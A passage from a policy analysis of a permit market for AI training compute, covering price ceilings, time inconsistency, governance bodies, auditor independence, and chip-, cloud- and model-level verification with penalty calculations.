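Carbon markets have many buyers. Even RECLAIM, which covered a single metropolitan area, included 364 facilities. A compute market would depend on a handful of developers, any of which could move the price alone. In the invented market with 100 permits at $100 million each, if one developer bought 20 extra permits and left them unused to hold back its rivals, the price for everyone else would rise to $160 million. With a hard ceiling at $150 million, the body would sell about three more permits and the tactic would do less harm. This advantage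 of a ceiling matters little in a large carbon market.

Buyers can also have reasons to pay more than a permit is worth to them. Companies that owned power plants in the RECLAIM area paid significantly more for permits in 2000 and 2001 than other buyers. They may not have minded, because high permit costs helped justify high electricity prices. An AI developer might overpay to keep permits away from a competitor.

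Demand for compute also grows far faster than demand for carbon permits. The EU's domestic emissions fell by 39% between 1990 and 2024 while its economy grew by 71%, so its cap has been falling along with emissions. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a reserve equal to 10% of the cap would cover only 25 days of growth. RGGI's permit price took 11 years to rise from $4 to a little over $22. In the earlier example of steadily growing demand, the permit price rose almost as much in three years, even though demand grew by much less than fourfold a year.

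For this reason, a carbon market's trigger prices would be a poor guide for setting a compute ceiling. RGGI's trigger rose by about 7% a year between 2021 and 2025, and companies exhausted the reserve in two of those five years. A compute ceiling that rose that slowly would soon turn the scheme into a tax.

The last difference is that the RGGI states can make up for the 8.1 million reserve permits they released in March 2025 by lowering the cap later. With compute, one developer could use all 16.7 extra permits from the earlier example to train a single model, and lowering the cap the next year would not make that model less dangerous. Carbon markets don't need an equivalent of a limit on single training runs, so they offer no evidence of how well such a limit would work alongside a price band.

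## Who would set the cap and the prices

Developers who doubt that a government will keep to its later caps will plan for looser ones. Their plans can then pressure the government into loosening the caps, even if it intended to keep them. Advocates of an independent body want to take some decisions away from the politicians who would face that pressure.

### Why a promised cap can unravel

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, the government does better to pay for dams and levees than to let the houses flood. People expect this protection, so they build there, and the government ends up paying for it.

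Data centres could be like the houses. Suppose the government promises not to issue ten extra permits in year three. A developer is considering a $1.5 billion data centre that is useful only with those permits. With them, it would earn $2.7 billion before paying for the building and the permits, but the extra training would do $2 billion of expected harm. Society would therefore lose $0.8 billion from the whole project, so the government is right to promise not to issue the permits.

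If the developer builds anyway, the $1.5 billion has already been spent by year three, so the government compares $2.7 billion of earnings with $2 billion of harm, and issuing the permits looks better by $0.7 billion. A developer that foresees this and expects to pay $100 million per permit will make $0.2 billion by ignoring the promise. If it expected to pay a ceiling price of $150 million, it would lose $0.3 billion and would not build. A price ceiling can therefore protect the cap, provided developers also believe that the government won't lower the ceiling.

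Kydland and Prescott give a two-period version of the argument. S is an agreed measure of social welfare, π₁ and π₂ are the government's policies in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ are the decisions of the people affected. X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could commit itself in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

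(∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect of the expected later policy on people's earlier decisions, such as whether to build the data centre. By the second period nobody can change those decisions, so a government choosing its policy afresh ignores this effect, even if it cares about the future and understands the economy perfectly. Kydland and Prescott conclude that governments often do better by following a rule than by choosing the best action at each moment.

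Carbon markets offer some evidence that firms discount such promises. *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* (Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues, 2014) cites surveys in which the share of participants who expected the EU's carbon market to exist after 2020 fell from 77% in 2011 to 69% in 2013. Grosjean and colleagues also interviewed 23 experts in early 2013, most of whom named political uncertainty and a lack of credibility as key structural problems. But recession and imported credits also pushed down the carbon price, so its fall doesn't measure how much firms distrusted the EU.

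*Credible carbon policy* (2003), an economics paper, attributes the problem to governments' conflicting objectives, investments that firms cannot reverse, and the ease of breaking promises later. It recommends an energy or carbon agency. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* proposes an environmental policymaker modelled on a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does. A compute board that gave harm one and a half times its normal weight would count $2 billion of harm as $3 billion, which exceeds the data centre's $2.7 billion of earnings. The board would refuse the permits, and a developer that expected this would not build.

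Such a board would sometimes refuse permits it should issue. If a discovery made ten permits worth $2.7 billion when used in existing data centres, the board would still refuse them, and society would forgo $0.7 billion.

### Which decisions to delegate

A legislature can write the price floor and ceiling into law, so a price band does not require an independent body. Grosjean and colleagues treat the degree of price control and the degree of delegation as separate choices. A legislature could run the market itself, write an automatic rule, or give an agency a goal and let it choose the means. Rules are more predictable, but an agency with discretion can respond to unforeseen events.

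| Decision | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cap path | The legislature, with a range for adjustments by the body | It settles how much risk and lost benefit the public accepts |
| Price band | The legislature sets the first band and a formula for changing it | Developers need to know it years ahead |
| Reserve sales | An automatic rule that the body administers | Discretion would invite lobbying when prices are high |
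| Risk multipliers | The body | They depend on confidential evidence about each developer |
| Holding limits | The body, under a legal maximum | It can see who is buying and hoarding permits |
| Penalties | The legislature sets the scale, the body applies it, and courts hear appeals | Heavy fines need legal authority and a right of appeal |
| Emergency stops | The body, for a short fixed period | A vote could take longer than the emergency |

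The range for the cap is the most important of these. Under the limited adjustment described earlier, the body could cut the cap by 10% to 50% a year, and a cut of less than 10% would require a new law. Experts could then respond to danger with larger cuts, but neither they nor ministers could go below the 10% minimum because a developer with an unused data centre asked them to.

The legislature could still give in to pressure to raise the cap, so the law might delay any increase by two years. A developer that built a data centre in the hope of extra permits would then have to leave it idle until they arrived. But the delay would cause problems if the cap proved much too tight, which is another reason to use the price ceiling to relieve sudden shortages.

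### Central banks, boards and committees

Existing bodies differ mainly in whether they decide or only advise. The table also includes the technical body proposed in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI.

| Body | Mandate | Appointment | Funding | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | The president nominates governors for terms of up to 14 years, and the Senate confirms them | Its own income | Makes monetary policy without needing approval |
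| California Air Resources Board | Air quality and the state's climate targets | Mostly the governor, with Senate confirmation | State budget, including fees | Writes the carbon market's rules within state law |
| UK Climate Change Committee | Advice on carbon budgets and reports on progress | The UK's national governments | The same governments | Advises, while ministers propose budgets and Parliament approves them |
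| Coalition Technical Body (proposed) | Carrying out an international limit on AI | The United States and China choose a director-general for four years, renewable once | Contributions from members of the ruling council | Can change some limits for 30 days, subject to veto |

The Federal Reserve is the most insulated of the four. Apolitical's *Is the key to saving the climate less meddling from politicians* cites studies that link independent central banks to lower inflation. Countries that dislike inflation may be more likely to create such banks, so independence may not explain the whole difference. A central bank can compare its record with published inflation figures, but a compute body would have no equally clear measure of danger.

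California's board is less independent but has narrower tasks. The 2017 law that required a hard price ceiling also created an advisory committee of experts on emissions markets. The board doesn't have to follow the committee's advice, but the committee can criticise the market's design in public. A similar committee for compute could publish its own estimate of how many permits developers had banked and say whether the ceiling was too low.

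In Britain, ministers who propose a carbon budget different from the one the Climate Change Committee recommends must explain why. They can still abandon a target, but doing so is embarrassing. Party competition was a major reason for the committee's creation in 2008, and it appealed to the government partly because it could take the blame for unpopular decisions. A government might likewise want a compute body to take the blame when permit prices rise.

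Proposals for a carbon central bank would delegate more. Grosjean and colleagues describe one by de Perthuis and Trotignon that would let an authority adjust permit auctions in the short term and the cap in the longer term, without limits on price. Worldcrunch's *A BCC is needed to keep CO2 emissions in check* instead proposes an EU body that alone would issue permits, and whose only objective would be to set a single carbon price and how it would rise over time. Both bodies would report to the European Parliament. Applied to compute, the Worldcrunch model would be close to a tax controlled by experts. Grosjean and colleagues find most of the proposals they review vague about the authority's mandate and tools.

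A compute body could have long terms for its members and secure funding, but limited legal powers. One per cent of the $10 billion from the hypothetical auction would give it $100 million a year. The law should fix that budget in advance and send the rest of the revenue to the treasury. Otherwise the body would have a financial reason to sell as many permits as possible at the ceiling price.

### International bodies

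In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would develop safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and countries followed them, and promote research and wider access to the benefits. The agency would not limit total training compute, and Belfield does not say how governments would appoint its head or fund it.

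The agency would grow in five stages. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and then share data and methods. Governments would next agree on common safeguards at AI summits, then monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. The agency would get its leverage from a linked chip agreement, under which member countries would not export large numbers of advanced chips to a country that failed to meet the agency's standards.

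If governments also gave this agency a cap to manage, its two goals could conflict. When permit prices rose, promoting access would require issuing more permits, while keeping development safe might require issuing fewer. The agency could also take too long to gain the necessary powers. Belfield notes that the IAEA was founded 13 years before its model agreement on inspections. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, so its cap would not cover the main rival.

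Scher and colleagues propose an executive council formed by the United States and China. Both countries would have to agree on every new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could dismiss the director-general at any time. The technical body would therefore have little independence, but the two vetoes would be a defence against time inconsistency. If one government wanted to loosen the training limit after its companies had built too many data centres, it would need the other's consent. The vetoes would not help if both governments wanted to loosen the limit, or if one broke the agreement.

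In an emergency, the director-general could change the training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A permit scheme could copy this rule for emergency stops. It probably could not copy the requirement that American and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing every run above the monitoring threshold. If it did, a developer could buy all the permits it needed and still be unable to train because a rival's government objected.

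### Capture, democratic control and slow data

Most people who can judge a frontier training run are current or former employees of the few companies that carry them out. A regulator that hires from these companies may adopt their views, and its staff may hope to return to jobs there. Keeping decisions with ministers would not avoid this problem, because companies also lobby ministers, and ministers need the same experts.

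Trading makes it somewhat harder for developers to capture the body, because their interests differ. In the invented market, raising the cap by ten permits would save $750 million for a developer with 25 permits to buy, but a developer with 20 to sell would lose $600 million and would argue to the body against the increase. Trading doesn't provide this check when all developers want the same thing, such as lenient safety assessments. Cooling-off periods for staff and published reasons for each decision would help in those cases.

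The objection about democratic control is hardest to answer for the cap path. The economist Henry Ergas, whom Grosjean and colleagues cite, argues that politicians should choose the path of carbon emissions because the stakes are high and the science, economics and global politics are uncertain. The same reasons apply to AI, so the table assigns the cap path to the legislature. An elected majority could also change the body's mandate or abolish it.

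That power limits how much independence can achieve. Australia created a Climate Change Authority in 2011 because the governing Labor Party and the Greens could not agree on an emissions target. By the time the authority recommended a cut of 15%, voters had elected a government that was already dismantling the country's climate policy. Grosjean and colleagues add that a government could end a carbon authority's independence without feeling any ill effects for years. The same could be true of compute, since loosening a cap might at first bring only better models and higher profits.

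Better reporting can reduce the problem of slow data. If demand for training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 41% in three months and 12% in one. A body that relied on quarterly figures would often have badly outdated information about the market. It could require monthly reports, and an automatic ceiling would respond to the permit price without waiting for them. But the permit price reflects what compute is worth to developers, not how dangerous their models are, so the body would also need separate safety warnings and the power to act on them before the next auction.

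### Whether the evaluators are independent

Risk multipliers would make evaluators' judgments worth a lot of money to developers. In the earlier example, an evaluator who lowered a developer's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would save that developer $700 million on a single run.

David Sacks has already questioned the independence of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. In the September post that Townhall quotes, he told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending METR is independent" and described it as intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. The post gives no details of the alleged ties, and Townhall's article includes no reply from METR. The accusation doesn't show that METR has ever softened a result, but financial or personal ties would be a legitimate concern even if it never had.

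Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend safeguards against such ties. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR and other evaluation organisations, so people in the field recognise the problem but also have an interest in how governments solve it.

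Under a permit scheme, the independent body could choose the auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from auction revenue, so that an auditor who reported bad news would not lose a client. Two teams could assess each developer separately, and the body could publish any large disagreement between them. These measures would not remove friendships or shared beliefs between auditors and developers.

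### What California and New York can do now

The newest American AI oversight bodies have much weaker powers than a permit regulator would need. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest ones also send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions and recommends updates. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

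New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and publish annual reports. From January 2027, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These agencies can collect information useful to a permit body, and New York's office could become a specialist regulator. But neither law lets officials cap a developer's training compute, sell permits or set a permit price. The penalties are also far too small to enforce a cap. If a permit cost $100 million, a developer that trained without one and paid a $3 million fine would save $97 million. A state that wanted to run a permit market would need a new law, with penalties tied to the permit price and the power to stop a training run before it finished.

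## How permits could be verified at chip, cloud and model level

A fine of any size deters violations only if the regulator can detect them. Under a permit scheme, the regulator has to establish how much compute a developer used, who was behind the run, whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, and whether the developer surrendered each permit only once.

The easiest of these checks is that each permit is surrendered only once. The independent body can give every permit a serial number and list its current owner in a registry. When a developer surrenders a permit, the body cancels the number and records which training run it covered, so nobody can use it again. The other checks are harder because the computation happens inside somebody else's data centre.

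To see what each check can contribute, suppose a developer rents 190,000 H100 chips for 90 days to train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. Pre-training takes 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 1.4 × 10^26, for a total of 5 × 10^26. If each permit covers 10^26 FLOP and costs $100 million, the developer owes five permits, worth $500 million. This example leaves out the developer's experiments, which would also need permits.

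### Chip level

The regulator first needs to know which chips exist and who owns them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and lists a registry of advanced chips as achievable in the near term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, which makes a registry easier to set up.

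Registering new chips is easier than finding those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Smaller or unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million or so. The example run uses less than 1% of the world's chips, so a registry that missed a few per cent could miss enough chips for several runs of this size. A run at a single site would still be hard to hide, because satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and this run would need about 19 times that.

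A chip can also show roughly where it is by answering an encrypted challenge from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply rules out distant places. According to Ansari, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. These location checks would help a regulator notice when registered chips had moved abroad, but would not show what the chips compute.

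Usage metering would measure the computation itself. The H100 already has counters that record FLOP, but its makers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest owner. In a stronger design, thousands of small security circuits across the chip would each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

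Such an allowance could work almost like a permit. When the developer surrendered five permits, the regulator would load each of the 190,000 chips with an allowance of about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. A chip that used up its allowance would stop until the developer surrendered more permits. But a simple meter counts all operations alike, so the developer would also need permits to serve customers unless something else distinguished that work from training.

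No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meters would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. A cap that fell by 10% a year from 2027 would be at about half its original level by then, so the scheme would have to work for years without them.

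Chips can also sign reports with a secret key, which lets a regulator check which chip produced a report and that nobody altered it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes reports that would give the amount of compute used while keeping the model and its data private. The H100 can already sign some reports, but Ansari found in April 2026 that the underlying security features did not yet support work spread across several chips.

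Expiring licences would go further by stopping chips whose owners did not comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines them with FLOP limits and a chip registry. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The regulator could issue 90-day licences for the example run once it had received the five permits. But a technical fault or a political dispute at the licensing office could halt an entire data centre.

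### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors could look for hidden training by checking a random sample of chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that each chip save snapshots, at random times, of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would store the snapshots, and inspectors would have access to a hash of each one, a short code that identifies the snapshot without revealing its contents. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check them for tampering, and ask the developer to match every hash to a declared training run. An unmatched hash would be evidence of hidden training.

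The number of inspections needed each year is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (m/C) × (1 − e^(−30f)))

- n is the number of chips that inspectors examine in a year.
- p is the chance of catching the hidden run.
- m is the smallest number of chips that could complete the run in a year.
- C is the number of chips from which inspectors choose.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day. The 30 is there because inspectors want to catch the run within 30 days of its end.

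Suppose a developer that owns 100,000 H100s hides the example run and spreads it over a year to use as few chips as possible. The run would need about 15,900 chips at their full rated speed, or 16% of the developer's chips. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, each has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. Inspecting one chip at random therefore has a 15% chance of finding evidence of the run, and 14 such inspections a year have a 90% chance of catching it.

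If inspectors were sampling from 20.2 million such chips worldwide, they would need to make about 3,100 inspections a year. Shavit expects an inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, so three or four people could do the work. Detecting a hidden run a hundred times smaller would require about 310 inspectors, slightly more than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The cost of inspection therefore depends mostly on the size of the smallest run that inspectors must detect.

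These numbers assume that every chip is registered and saves snapshots as it should. Chips sold before the scheme began would often lack the necessary security features, which their owners might be unable to add. Shavit also notes that it is hard to determine on the chip itself whether it is being used to train a model or, say, simulate the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Cloud level

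When developers rent chips, the regulator can get information from the company that owns them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposes that cloud providers check their customers much as banks do. Before supplying 190,000 H100s, the provider would confirm who owns and controls the customer, then check the permit registry to see whether the customer holds five permits. Providers already collect names, addresses and payment details. Customers can falsify some of these, so very large orders would need the more thorough checks that banks make on risky clients. Few customers place such orders, which keeps the cost down.

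Billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long, and they are hard for customers to alter. The regulator can convert chip-hours into FLOP by multiplying them by the chip's rated speed and by its utilisation, the share of that speed it achieves in practice. At 10^15 operations a second and 34% utilisation, 190,000 chips perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Small differences in these assumptions are worth a lot of money. If utilisation were 40%, the run would have used 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer would owe almost one more permit. The chips' rated speed also matters. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but at a rated speed of 10^15 operations a second it would take about 38,000. A regulator that used the 60,000 figure to estimate compute from the number of chips would charge the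 developer in the example for about three permits instead of five.

Billing records do give a firm upper limit on the permits owed. At 100% utilisation, the 190,000 chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would require 15 permits. The law could presume 50% utilisation unless the developer proved a lower figure. Under that presumption the developer would owe about 7.4 permits, so it would save roughly $235 million by opening its usage records to an auditor.

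Billing records have gaps, though. Each provider's records cover only its own chips, so the regulator would have to add up each customer's use across providers. Many developers own data centres and rent nothing. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, so it would be reporting on itself. In those cases, auditors would have to inspect the records that a separate provider would otherwise supply.

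### Telling training from inference

The scheme also has to separate training from inference, because serving customers requires no permit. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists some signs of a large training run: tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate, regular patterns of traffic between them, and little traffic to the internet. Providers already monitor much of this to keep their data centres running well. In one test that the paper cites, software sorted AI workloads into ten types of model with 95% accuracy, but it was not tested on separating training from inference.

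Software that distinguishes training from inference with 95% accuracy could still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts ten large training runs and 1,000 large inference jobs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each. It will flag nine or ten training runs and 50 inference jobs, so more than four-fifths of its flags will be false alarms. The provider would need to ask the flagged customers for explanations before it reported anyone.

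Research in 2026 has come closer to showing whether chips are running undeclared training, which is what permit enforcement needs to know. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports two studies whose software recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, though it did much worse on some kinds of disguised training it had not seen before. Kimpson's own method learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. He clamped a sensor around the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds.

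An outside sensor is useful because the chip's owner does not control it and it picks up neither code nor data. But Kimpson tested only one chip, running a model with 168 million parameters, about one nine-thousandth the size of the model in the example, and recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 190,000 sensors would produce more than half a million false alarms a day. A regulator would have to look for many chips changing their behaviour together, and nobody appears to have tested that at this scale. The method also requires an honest initial recording of permitted work.

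Measuring hidden computation is harder than detecting it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide. Inspectors might therefore use these readings to decide where to look, but could not use them to calculate how many permits a developer owes.

### Model level

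The developer's own records provide another estimate. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text, engineers calculate pre-training compute with a simple rule:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words and word fragments. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to change the parameter. The model in the example has 1.5 trillion parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took 6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

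Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the parameter count N should include only those in use. A model that used a tenth of its 1.5 trillion parameters for each token would need about a tenth of the compute to train on the same text as one that used them all. Auditors would have to check the model's architecture as well as the compute calculation, because a false figure for active parameters could make the regulator's estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

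The law must also specify which operations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, which can add two operations per parameter for each token. The chips then perform about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, while the formula gives 3.6 × 10^26. A chip meter's reading and the developer's declaration would differ by more than one permit's worth of compute, even if the developer reported honestly.

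Reinforcement learning requires a different calculation because the model generates attempts and then learns from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. At eight operations per parameter for each token, the 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the example correspond to about 12 trillion tokens. A quarter of that computation goes to generating tokens, which could easily look like serving customers in sensor data, so the developer's records are probably more useful here than any outside measurement.

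### Re-running part of the training

Auditors can test those records without repeating the entire run. Under Shavit's proposal, the developer keeps the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the model saved throughout training, known as checkpoints. Auditors choose some checkpoints at random, repeat the training from each one to the next, and check whether the resulting parameters nearly match the saved ones. They never match exactly because hardware introduces small differences.

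If a developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals between checkpoints, and re-running a false interval always exposed it, 22 random re-runs would have a 90% chance of catching the developer. Repeating 1% of the example run would take 1,900 H100s for 90 days. Storage adds to the cost. At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of this model takes up 3 terabytes, so 1,000 take up 3 petabytes, before counting other data needed to resume training. Shavit thinks companies would accept adding 1% to their spending on training compute much more readily than adding 20%.

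The method also helps enforce a limit on single runs. Shavit would require every run to start from parameters that inspectors can verify are random, which stops a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. A permit scheme would need an exception for honest developers who continue training an older model.

Researchers have not yet shown that these tests are secure. Some researchers have fooled earlier versions with false records, and a government or a rich company could afford to spend more on deception than the original training cost. Re-runs also verify only the training that a developer declares. To rule out undeclared training, inspectors need to account for the rest of the developer's chips, which still requires the registry and random inspections.

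Audits are most useful when they compare sources that could disagree. If billing records imply 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer's files show the same total (3.6 × 10^26 for pre-training and 1.4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning), the developer could have cheated only by making both sets of records wrong in the same way. That is much harder when a separate cloud provider keeps the billing records.

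### Which checks are ready

The readiness ratings in the table follow Ansari.

| Check | Readiness in 2026 | Main cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near term | Tracking sales and transfers | Who owns which chips |
| Location checks by software | Near term | Under $1 million over several years | Approximate location |
| On-chip metering | Needs research | New chip designs | Number of operations |
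| Signed reports on training | Need research | Security that covers whole clusters | Only what the report contains |
| Expiring hardware licences | Need research | New chips, and lost work if renewal fails | Whether the owner has a valid licence |
| Customer identification | Near term | Background checks on a few large customers | Owners, key staff and purpose |
| Billing records | Ready | Low, since providers keep them already | Number of chips and hours |
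| Workload classification | Ready if customers cooperate | Investigating false alarms | Type of work |
| Partial re-runs | Need research | Chips and storage | Data and parameters, unless both stay in a sealed cluster |
| On-site inspection | Ready | Inspectors' time | Equipment and layout |

A government could start a domestic scheme with billing records, customer checks, inspections and declared figures. These are probably enough for a few well-known companies that face large fines and employ many people who could report a violation. A treaty between rival countries would need more, because they would want the meters and proofs that still need research.

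The leading treaty proposals also combine methods that are ready with methods that are not. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that seven include on-site inspectors. Four include cryptographic proof of training, and three each include re-running declared work and licences in a chip's firmware. Only two would have cloud providers identify their customers, although this is among the more practical measures for a domestic scheme. It may suit a treaty less well because a treaty has to restrain governments, which own data centres and could order a provider to keep quiet.

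Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous training falls. Inspectors can monitor declared chips just as closely when the threshold falls, but a small undeclared site looks much like any other building. They also found that the proposals pay less attention to finding hidden chips than to monitoring known sites.

### How large the penalty must be

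Let p be the chance that the regulator catches a violation, F the total penalty in money, and S the cost of the permits that the developer avoided buying. A developer interested only in money will comply if the expected penalty is larger than the saving:

p × F > S, so F > S / p

F includes the price of any permits the developer still has to buy after being caught. For the example run, S is $500 million at the normal permit price and $750 million at a ceiling of $150 million per permit.

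| Chance of detection | Minimum penalty at $100 million per permit | Minimum penalty at $150 million per permit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $556 million | $833 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 5% | $10 billion | $15 billion |

A price ceiling makes enforcement easier by limiting how much developers can save by not buying permits. Without a ceiling, a shortage that pushed the price to $300 million would raise the minimum penalty at 20% detection to $7.5 billion. The formula understates the incentive to cheat when no permits are available at any price. If a limit on single runs forbids a run worth $5 billion to the developer, the penalty at 20% detection would have to exceed $25 billion. Few companies could pay that, so the regulator would also need the power to stop the run or prosecute the people responsible.

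Several moderately good checks can replace one excellent check. If audits at the chip, cloud and model levels each had an independent 50% chance of finding a hidden run, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time, and the minimum penalty would fall from $1 billion to $571 million. But the three checks are unlikely to be independent. If there is a 30% chance that the chips are missing from every register, and all three checks fail when they are, the combined chance of detection is only 61%. A better search for unregistered chips would then raise that chance more than another test on the registered ones.

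Errors can also penalise honest developers. Suppose the regulator catches half of all violators but wrongly penalises 5% of developers that comply. Breaking the rules then raises the chance of a penalty by only 45 percentage points, so the penalty needed to deter violations rises from $1 billion to more than $1.1 billion. A developer that bought all its permits would still face an expected loss of at least $55 million. The regulator should therefore use sensor alarms only to trigger investigations, and should base penalties on records that the developer can challenge.

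### When the violator is a government

No court can fine a government that breaks an agreement with a rival, so in Gan's model from the discussion of Plan A, the punishment is that the other country resumes its own development. Each government receives a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to a pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If p is the probability that the other country responds in time, cheating has an expected payoff of 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), which is no better than keeping to the pause once p reaches about 32%.

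This number is encouragingly low, but it is only enough to make cheating unattractive. A government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of escaping detection in time. In Gan's example, cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. A country that fears even a single successful breach would want much better verification than is needed to deter cheating.

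Growth in compute raises the cost of monitoring further. The time available to respond to a breach shrinks by more than half in the first two years of the pause, so inspectors have to find violations about twice as fast to keep the same 32% chance. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months instead of 18.9. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not work even at the start. The payoffs are illustrative, so this sensitivity to the cost of monitoring matters more than the exact number of months.

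### The surveillance objection

A system that tracks chips, identifies customers and classifies computing workloads could also help a government watch or punish people for reasons unrelated to permits. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless use of hardware controls could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Companies would also worry about losing trade secrets to inspectors. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, and that better engineering cannot remove the political conflict. Countries that import chips have another reason to object, because whoever controls expiring licences could shut down their data centres.

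Supporters reply that the system would cover very few people. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Shavit leaves out personal computers and calls policing them highly unacceptable. He would also let developers and inspectors run checks on a sealed cluster that both sides trust, so that inspectors learn whether the records are correct without seeing the data or the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such checks to tax audits, which also examine private records after the event.

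This reply is persuasive for a scheme that covers a handful of companies and relies mainly on billing records and audits. It is less persuasive for remote shutdown, which gives officials a power they could easily misuse. A domestic permit scheme does not need remote shutdown, since a court or a cloud provider can stop a training run inside the country.

The reply also weakens as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, then after four years a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP could match the example run, and the scheme would have to monitor many more companies and universities to catch such runs. A legislature could protect them by setting a minimum size in law and barring the body from monitoring anyone below it. It would then have to accept that some dangerous models might eventually fall below the limit.

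## What permits would do to training costs and access

Developers that comply would pay for permits on top of their existing training costs. Permits for the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes pre-training and post-training, would cost $500 million at the invented normal price of $100 million each and $750 million at the ceiling of $150 million. Whether that is a lot depends mainly on what the chips cost.

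### The permit bill and the chip bill

Epoch AI converts FLOP into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so at the 34% utilisation assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million chip-hours. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, a newspaper report from October 2026, puts H100 rent at $2.77 an hour. At that rate, renting the chips for 10^26 FLOP costs about $229 million. NVIDIA's newer B200 rents for $5.86 an hour but is more than twice as fast, so its cost per FLOP is similar.

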